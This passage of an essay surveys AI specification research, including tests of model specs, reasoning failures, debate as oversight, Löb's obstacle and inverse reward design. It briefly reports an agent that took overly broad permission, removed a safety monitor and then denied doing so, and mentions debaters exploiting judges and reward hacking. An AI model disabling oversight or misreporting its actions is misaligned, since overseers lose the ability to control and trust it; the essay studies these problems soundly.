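
OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Spec, so it does not assume that the Spec's writers foresaw everything the text implies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the previous version of the Spec, mentions two further aids: a chain of command that ranks instructions by who gave them, and a preamble that serves as a guide where the text is ambiguous.

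Mowshowitz points out that the five values frequently conflict, and objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer. This is a good objection, because a model cannot learn from such examples which value should take priority. If honesty and care both favour a reply, that reply is consistent with ranking either value first.

Anthropic published the current form of its constitution in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one of the main problems with the 2023 version was that Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The new text relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer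 good judgment to strict rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. They explain their reasons at length so that Claude can apply them to new cases. Where the text needs interpreting, they want Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account their explanations and broader intentions.

To find the most coherent reading of a long document, a reader would have to compare the candidate readings of each passage with everything the other passages imply. A logically omniscient reader could do this immediately, but a language model has only the time it takes to answer a request, which may not be enough. And as with reflective equilibrium, two careful readers might arrive at different coherent readings.

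Models do not follow these texts perfectly even where the meaning is clear. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models complied with the version then in force, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the October version. A low score could mean either that the training failed or that the text gave no clear answer.

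### Searching for contradictions with 12 models

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in model specifications by finding requests on which models disagree. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". Most of these values are attractive on their own, so the difficulty arises when a request puts two of them in conflict.

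The values form about 5.5 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 pairs at random and had language models write a request for each in which the two values compete. The models also wrote two variants of each request, in which the user already leans towards one value or the other. In one example, a user who is presenting to a company's board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Doing the task as given conflicts with serving the business well. After discarding failed attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios, including about 300,000 that were distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models.

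Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each of the two competing values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed every response on the scale. The disagreement score for a scenario is

D = max(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the 12 scores for the first value and s₂ is the same for the second. Zhang and colleagues count disagreement as high if D is at least 1.5. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach that level. Eleven scoring 3 and one scoring 6 would not, since the standard deviation is then only about 0.8.

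Over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced it across most of the models. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show how easily a search finds conflicts that a committee of authors would miss. Even this search covered fewer than 3% of the pairs of values, and conflicts can also involve three values at once, which allows about six billion combinations.

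#### From disagreement to the text

Zhang and colleagues tested the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, then the only detailed public specification, to connect disagreement with the wording. They took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole Spec with each response and decided whether the response complied. In the table, a response fails if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

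| Responses of OpenAI's five models | Random scenarios | Scenarios dividing all 12 models | Scenarios dividing OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The increase in the second row is partly automatic, because the more five responses differ, the more likely it is that at least one breaks a rule. Greater variety should also make it more likely that at least one complies, so the numbers in the third row should fall, but they rise. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the scenarios by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, all five failed in 0.7% of those with the least disagreement and in 9.7% of those with the most.

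In some of these cases, Zhang and colleagues found that principles contradicted each other. One principle required the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others required it to avoid giving dangerous information. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher but the answer could cause harm, the model breaks a principle whether it helps or refuses. In other cases, the wording was vague. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer emphasized fairness and another's emphasized the market. The judges found that neither kept an objective point of view, but it is unclear what an objective answer would have been.

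The judges often disagreed too. Out of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and o3 flagged 35.5%, and they reached the same verdict on 67.5%. If they had flagged responses independently at those rates, they would have agreed on about 51%. In one case, a parent asked a model for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the course because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. The Spec's writers could have decided whether accuracy forbids omissions, but the text did not make this clear.

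#### What disagreement can show

Disagreement between models from different companies is weak evidence that any one company's text is unclear, because the companies may have trained their models to follow different rules, each of them clear. Comparing OpenAI's own models is better, but those models also differ in size and training. If one has learned to follow a clear rule and another has not, they will still disagree.

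Agreement between models doesn't show that a text is clear either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec said that no topic was off limits and contained a similar example in which the model was supposed to help a tobacco company. A text may also permit several answers on purpose. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges passed all the responses. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a lack of detail in the Spec, which is right if OpenAI wanted the more helpful answer every time.

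Proving that a specification contradicts itself on a request requires showing that no possible response complies. Five failed responses don't show this, because a sixth might have passed. Even among the scenarios that most divided OpenAI's models, at least one response passed in 90.3%. The study is therefore better evidence of vagueness than of contradiction. Its method is a good way for authors to find passages to rewrite, but not to confirm that they have found them all.

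### Whether a fixed text can keep up

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that better drafting will not be enough. Optimising for any fixed statement of values, whether a reward, a utility function or a constitution, cannot on this view keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. Spizzirri combines three older philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction or a whim, or may have misunderstood the question, and more records of the same kind will not distinguish these.
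- Values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued. There are then no correct weights for a designer to find. A text that requires a model to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict, and the model still has to settle it in each case.
- A system changes the world for which somebody wrote its values. Suppose designers require an assistant to obtain consent, by which they mean explicit approval. If users become emotionally attached to the assistant, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused.

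Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. A system that keeps several objectives without weighing them against each other must still choose one action, and the objectives themselves might change meaning in the meantime. Regular revision helps, but between revisions the system optimises for a fixed target, so each revision only replaces the old snapshot with "a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values develop through continuous interaction with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build one. He accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

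The example about consent seems to support a different conclusion. People can use the concept of consent they already had to see that the attached users have not properly consented. The mistake was to define consent as explicit approval. A specification that uses the ordinary word, and includes an instruction to follow its spirit, may cover a situation that nobody imagined when writing it. Hibbard's utility functions were to work similarly, by searching for the intended objects in a model of the world that the agent would learn later. This reply fails where people's existing concepts don't settle the question, as with the person who stops believing in ancestral ghosts, but it shows that a fixed text can apply correctly to a changing world.

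Berlin's argument also applies to people. Judges and parents have to choose between mercy and fairness without a common measure, and some of their choices are still better than others. A system whose values kept developing would face the same choices, and its interactions with people would only give it more facts about what they do. Spizzirri answers that the interactions would constitute the system's values rather than provide evidence about them. But then it is hard to see what would make those values good. Logical omniscience would not help with this, or with conflicts between values that have no common measure, because neither problem comes from a missed inference.

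### Easy consequences that models miss

When a specification relies on ordinary words, the model rather than the writer must infer what they imply in each case. Experiments show that language models can miss simple implications. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They called this gap the reversal curse.

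Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans designed a stricter test in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025). They trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so the models could not have seen the answers elsewhere. Suppose one training document states that Ada Brook is married to Tom Vale, and another that Tom Vale was born in Lyon. The researchers would then ask the model where Ada Brook's husband was born. The models had learned each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer if they first wrote out the intermediate step. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one without writing anything down, so the failure is not a general inability to take two steps at once.

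This resembles the problem of access that Schwarz described in people, but the pattern is odder. Nearly anyone who had both facts about Ada Brook in mind would combine them. A model may fail to, depending on how it learned the facts and whether it is allowed to write before answering. The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones usually reason in writing. But a model can write out an intermediate step only if something prompts it to look for one.

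Another way to test inference is to ask for probabilities. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked models to forecast sets of logically related events, such as an event and its negation. They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against the models' answers (a Dutch book).

These relations are as obvious as the one between "sunny and windy" and "sunny", so a bounded agent has little excuse for violating them. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. However, consistency is far from sufficient for accuracy. A forecaster that gives every event and its negation a probability of 0.5 passes the negation check, even though its forecasts carry no information about which events will happen.

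#### Stated values and actual choices

Specifications consist largely of general principles, so it matters whether a model that endorses a principle also acts on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this in 24 models, using 16 values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. To find a model's stated preferences, they asked it which of two values mattered more. To find its revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions that favour different values. They then compared the two resulting rankings of the 16 values, using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

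The results depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation varied widely across models. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas as well, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

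Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract questions, this removed weak preferences and kept strong ones. But some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma, so little remained to rank. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a model that is neutral on nine-tenths of them leaves only 12 comparisons. A correlation near zero may therefore reflect missing data rather than inconsistent preferences.

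A gap between the two rankings is not necessarily a failure of logic either. Someone who thinks honesty generally matters more than loyalty may still keep a friend's trivial secret, because the general ranking does not entail a verdict on every case. "Depends" is often the right answer to the abstract question of which value matters more. If a model's two rankings do conflict, Elga and Rayo's table could represent them in separate rows.

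Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, which is close to what a specification does. The instruction modestly improved the match between choices and ranking in a few small models, but worsened it in many others, including all the Claude models tested. They cite earlier work in which a similar technique improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. So adding principles to a prompt may make each one less effective. The constitution and the Model Spec also shape training, which this experiment did not test.

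#### Instructions that models read too broadly

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as giving broader permission than anyone intended, and Constantin mentions one that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The incident is worrying, but it doesn't establish whether the agent missed an inference. The agent may have failed to see that permission to do a task did not include permission to disable its monitor, or it may have seen this and gone ahead because its training rewarded finishing tasks. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to check whether the agent could state the limits of its instructions when asked and whether it kept to them while working.

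### Hard theorems that models find

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2, 2026, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional complex space of two or more dimensions, every such operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not. The article also reports that an internal Anthropic model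 found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

This conclusion follows from principles that mathematicians had already accepted, but no human had derived it before a language model did. Other language models have missed conclusions as easy as where Ada Brook's husband was born. This difference makes more sense if what an agent infers depends on which question it is considering and how much work it does on that question. It would be puzzling if logical ability were a single quantity, with logical omniscience as its maximum. The model that solved the invariant subspace problem had a precise question and could write out intermediate steps. The models that failed on invented facts had to answer at once, and they were also much weaker.

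The success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that a capable model could work out many implications of a specification if asked, but weaker evidence that it will notice them during ordinary work. A user who asks for a clean desktop does not also ask which files they would miss if the model deleted them, so the model has to consider that without being asked.

Mathematics also has the advantage of proof checkers. Developers can have a model try many arguments, keep only those that pass, and train it on the results. No comparable tool exists for checking whether a specification permits an action. When Zhang and colleagues needed such judgments, they had to use other language models, and the two that agreed most often still differed on 23% of the responses.

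## Trusting conclusions one cannot derive oneself

A developer who asks a capable model what a specification permits often cannot work out the answer independently, and so has to decide whether to trust the model. An AI system that designs its own successor faces a similar decision, because the successor is supposed to reach conclusions that the system cannot.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

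Suppose a chess champion plays a beginner. A spectator who plays no better than the beginner can be almost certain that the champion will win, but cannot say which moves the champion will make, because anyone who could predict all the moves could play as well as the champion. The spectator's confidence comes from the champion's record and from the assumption that the champion wants to win. If somebody had secretly paid the champion to lose, the spectator would be right about the champion's strength but wrong about the result.

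Soares and Fallenstein use the name "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict such agents. A system cannot assess a smarter successor by checking what it would do in every situation, because that would require already knowing whatever the successor was going to work out. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general running a whole war is much harder, since a good general thinks of strategies that nobody expected.

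### Löb's obstacle

Soares and Fallenstein start with formal proof, which engineers already use when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Suppose a system acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and must decide whether to build a faster successor that will also act only on proofs in T. Ideally, it could reason that its own proofs are sound and that the successor's proofs will be of the same kind, so they will be sound too.

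The system cannot foresee which proofs the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that any statement with a proof in T is true. But by Löb's theorem, whenever T proves "if A has a proof in T, then A is true", T also proves A. (The same theorem leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill.) If T could prove the guarantee for every statement, it could prove it for "1 + 1 = 3", and so would also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A consistent T can therefore prove the guarantee only for statements it can already prove. The system could instead check each of the successor's proofs as it arrived, but then the successor could never act faster than the system can check.

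T can prove that a weaker formal system is sound. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* therefore warns that, in the most obvious design, each generation would have to use weaker mathematics than the one before. One way to postpone this is to start with stronger mathematics than the system needs. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, and the series lasts for ten generations. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a series of this kind in proof-checking software in 2015. An adviser suggests a similar solution in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy collected while deciding whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),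 where Soares and Fallenstein worked.

### Trusting one's own credences

In 2013 Christiano proposed replacing proof with probability. No consistent formal system of this kind can define which of its own statements are true, but Christiano thought that one might still be able to describe its own credences almost exactly. Write P(A) for the system's credence in A. His reflection principle is:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

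In other words, if the system's credence in A lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* tests this on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if the system's credence is 29% and false if it is 30%. A system that knew its own credence exactly would know whether the sentence was true, so it could not keep either credence. Christiano's system has a credence extremely close to 30% but is unsure which side of 30% it falls on. It assigns about a 30% chance to being slightly under and a 70% chance to being slightly over, and it is certain that its credence lies between 29.99% and 30.001%.

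The proof shows that such credences exist but not how to compute them, and according to the post, nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use them. A comment on the post describes a further difficulty. Let G be the sentence "the agent's credence in G is below 0.1". The agent can choose an option that pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or an option that pays 5. Its credence in G is about 0.1, so the first option looks worth about 9. But the principle allows the agent to be nearly certain that it will not take the first option, and to think G probably true conditional on taking it. The agent then takes the 5, much like the agent that proved the $10 bill worthless.

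Logical inductors handle such sentences similarly. A program can compute their prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences, each true if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The prices converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether the next one will be above or below it.

They also prove that a logical inductor's price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to set later. Roughly, if it priced a share at 40 cents while expecting to price it at 60 cents next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Their self-trust theorem goes further. Ignoring some details, it states that

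P_now(φ, supposing that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, an inductor may now assign a sentence a low probability. But its current probability for the sentence, conditional on later assigning it more than 95%, is at least 95%. It defers to its later probabilities without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind them, as the spectator defers to the champion.

The theorem needs an exception for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not trust a later self that prices φ at exactly 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a gradual threshold, which counts a price slightly above p as only partly above it.

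Like provability induction, the theorem guarantees nothing about any single sentence. It also applies only to the inductor's own later prices, not to those of a successor with a different program. Even a successor with accurate credences could use them to pursue an objective that its parent would reject.

A logical inductor can learn to trust some other reasoners. One based on Peano arithmetic learns to expect that a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, will produce no contradiction within any computable length of proof, if that theory is consistent. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before anyone finds the contradictions. But learning that a stronger reasoner never contradicts itself is not enough to justify believing it, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when the false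 axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added.

### Judges who can check only one step

A human overseer may be able to check any single step of an argument but not have time to check them all. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to make use of this limited ability. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and a second looks for faults. The second model claims that a function returns a wrong value, the first traces the calculation, and the second disputes a single step that calls a software library. The judge then only has to look up how one version of that library behaves.

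A similar procedure can settle a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose the debaters disagree about what a program outputs after 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps. One debater states the output and what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If the output is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake. The opponent picks a half, the first debater states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After 30 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

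Each extra round of debate doubles the length of calculation that the judge can rule on, so a judge with polynomial time can settle questions that take exponentially many steps, provided the memory's contents are short enough to write down. These questions form the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge need not read the whole debate. For an input of n bits, the number of bits the judge has to read can grow as slowly as log n, which means that doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of bits.

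These results assume best play by debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, an honest debater has to know what the memory contains at every midpoint, which generally requires running the whole calculation. A bounded debater may be unable to do this, and a dishonest opponent can exploit that inability.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors, so the opponent cannot tell which range to challenge. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in experiments.

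One remedy is to make the debaters write an argument complete enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In the software example, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, because it would no longer be possible to examine only the disputed part.

### Betting on where the mistake is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol does not require the critic to find the mistake. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim in turn, and in the last round a human judges the small claim that is left. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is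 wrong.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's probability is off by only a quarter. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about a sixteenth, and after ten rounds to about one in a million. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obscure argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

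The main theorem is that Bob can avoid losing on average to any dishonest Alice while using computing power comparable to hers. "Comparable" here means within a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice must divide each claim into only a few subclaims per round.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ = 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim that most studies favour the drug has at most a 4% chance of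 being wrong. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error at each step allows up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, and suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects a mistake in their original definition of stability. Even stable arguments can take a lot of training, since the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ten rounds would take about 1,000 debates if ρ is 2, and about a million if ρ is 4.

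A debater that wins honestly can still be harmful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater could disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

### Experiments with real judges

Theoretical work on debate, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. Real judges have prior beliefs and make mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, with one true statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns, and judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about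 the technology. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one side.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, asked about a related point after a debate | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
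| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped the human judges, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions, but the p-value for that gain is 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence for it. The results for AI judges were mixed, and adding more of them did not significantly help. In panels of similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer adopted the right one.

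*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps AI judges. One model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming task or visual puzzle, a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with both the proposer and the critic than with the proposer alone. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and a single critique worked about as well as a longer debate.

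In the other two combinations the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. This is sensible, but measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge requires tasks with known answers, and overseers most need help with questions whose answers they cannot look up.

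Developers can also use debates to train models. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on another model's ratings. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

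### True statements that somebody has selected

A debater who never says anything false can still mislead a judge by choosing which facts to mention. The standard advice is to consider how the speaker chooses. For example, someone who hears a salesman cite five favourable reviews should ask how likely the salesman would have been to do so if most of the other reviews were bad.

Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no program can fully follow this advice, even when the speaker is honest and it is easy to predict what the speaker will say next. He considers a listener with four properties:

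- It gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a program could list.
- It believes whatever the speaker says.
- Its credences in a statement and in the statement's negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute its credences.

Suppose the speaker starts listing theorems of Peano arithmetic. After enough of them, the listener becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually list every theorem. Since the listener believes the speaker, its credence must be above 50% in each theorem, including those it has not heard yet, and therefore below 50% in each theorem's negation. A program could then separate the theorems from the sentences that Peano arithmetic refutes by looking up the listener's credences. No program can do that, so no listener has all four properties.

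Demski presents this result informally, as a theorem or conjecture. He considers the objection that a realistic listener would never treat a speaker as perfectly honest. He does not find the objection appealing but admits he has no strong argument against it. He also has no convincing practical case in which the standard advice fails. The result seems less worrying for a judge ruling on one short debate than for a system trying to anticipate everything an informant might ever say.

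A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its prices need not be consistent on any given day. It accepts theorems in any order, without information about how they were chosen, and traders correct the prices if the selection follows a pattern they can exploit.

### Whether alignment needs a theory of logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost all of a smarter-than-human system's reasoning will involve logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory and game theory leave out. They therefore think designers need a better theory before they can say what it would mean for such a system to reason reliably.

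Soares and Fallenstein compare this with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method, which searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could complete that search, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without understanding the ideal method. They acknowledge that theory has often come after practice in other fields, but they do not want to take that chance where mistakes could kill people.

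Open Philanthropy's advisers were doubtful. One shared the scepticism of Christiano, who had helped to develop the theory. This adviser expected that self-reference would not cause problems for a system that judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and that developers would probably train systems to reason well and find out by experience how reliable the systems were. Another adviser expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it was useful.

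Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he expected a rule of thumb to work badly if the method it approximates would fail. He thought a finite tower of formal systems helped "in a sense" but left the underlying problem unsolved. He believed the real disagreement was probably about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of system came first.

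Developers have since built roughly what the first adviser predicted. They train and test language models, and nobody proves that a model's reasoning is sound before using it. Löb's obstacle therefore looks much less urgent than it did in 2014. But the obfuscated arguments problem can affect any debater with limited computing power, even one that never uses formal logic, and more testing will not reveal a flaw that nobody can locate. Overseers still seem to need some theory of what bounded reasoners can and cannot find out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one from complexity theory, which does not depend on a general account of how to assign credences to logical statements.

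## Goals left open to later correction

Debate and similar methods help an overseer check a system's conclusions. Designers can also prepare for mistakes in the objective itself by building a system that people can correct once they see more of what the objective implies. Some of these designs make the system unsure of its objective. Others add a rule that it must accept correction, or limit how hard it pursues any objective.

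### A stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has in mind places with only those kinds of ground. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward scores arbitrarily because she never considered it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

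Their robot instead treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the cases she considered. People interpret each other like this. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. The robot's inference has five steps:

1. Start with a range of rewards that Alice might really want, and a credence in each.
2. Work out how the robot would behave, in the environment Alice had in mind, if it maximised the reward she wrote.
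3. For each reward she might really want, calculate how good that behaviour would be. The better it is, the likelier it is that someone with those wishes would write what Alice wrote.
4. Update the credences.
5. In a new environment, choose the route whose worst score, across the rewards that are still plausible, is highest.

The formula for the fourth step is

P(w | Alice's reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

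Here w gives a weight to each kind of ground, φ lists how much of each kind the robot crosses in step 2, and w·φ is the total score. A higher β means Alice is better at writing rewards, and Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the rewards she could have written add up to 1. Her environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither w·φ nor Z(w). The robot's credences about lava therefore do not change, unless its prior linked lava to dirt or grass, and it can tell that Alice's reward is no guide to lava.

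The last step, planning for the worst case, matters because uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose the robot loses a point for each step it takes, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves four steps. The robot has a credence of 0.8 that lava is harmless and 0.2 that crossing it loses 10 points. The expected loss from the lava is 2 points, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, since losing 10 points is worse than losing 4.

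In the original experiment, simulated robots learned from maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, then crossed maps that were 5% lava. The robots that used this inference entered the lava less often than those that took the reward literally, even when they had no category for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could classify lava as the target. The experimenters supplied the flawed rewards themselves, so the results don't show how well the method fits the mistakes people make.

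Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The range of rewards it starts with also has to include one close to what Alice really wants. Calculating Z(w) means solving a planning problem for every reward she could have written, so the robot has to approximate it, for example by sampling.

Another limitation, which matters more for bounded designers, is that inverse reward design assumes Alice roughly knows what her reward implies in the environment she had in mind. The designers of the boat race had that game in mind and still didn't know what their reward implied. The method would take the boat's circling as evidence that they wanted it. So it helps with situations that designers never considered, but it can make things worse when they considered a situation and didn't see what their reward would lead to.

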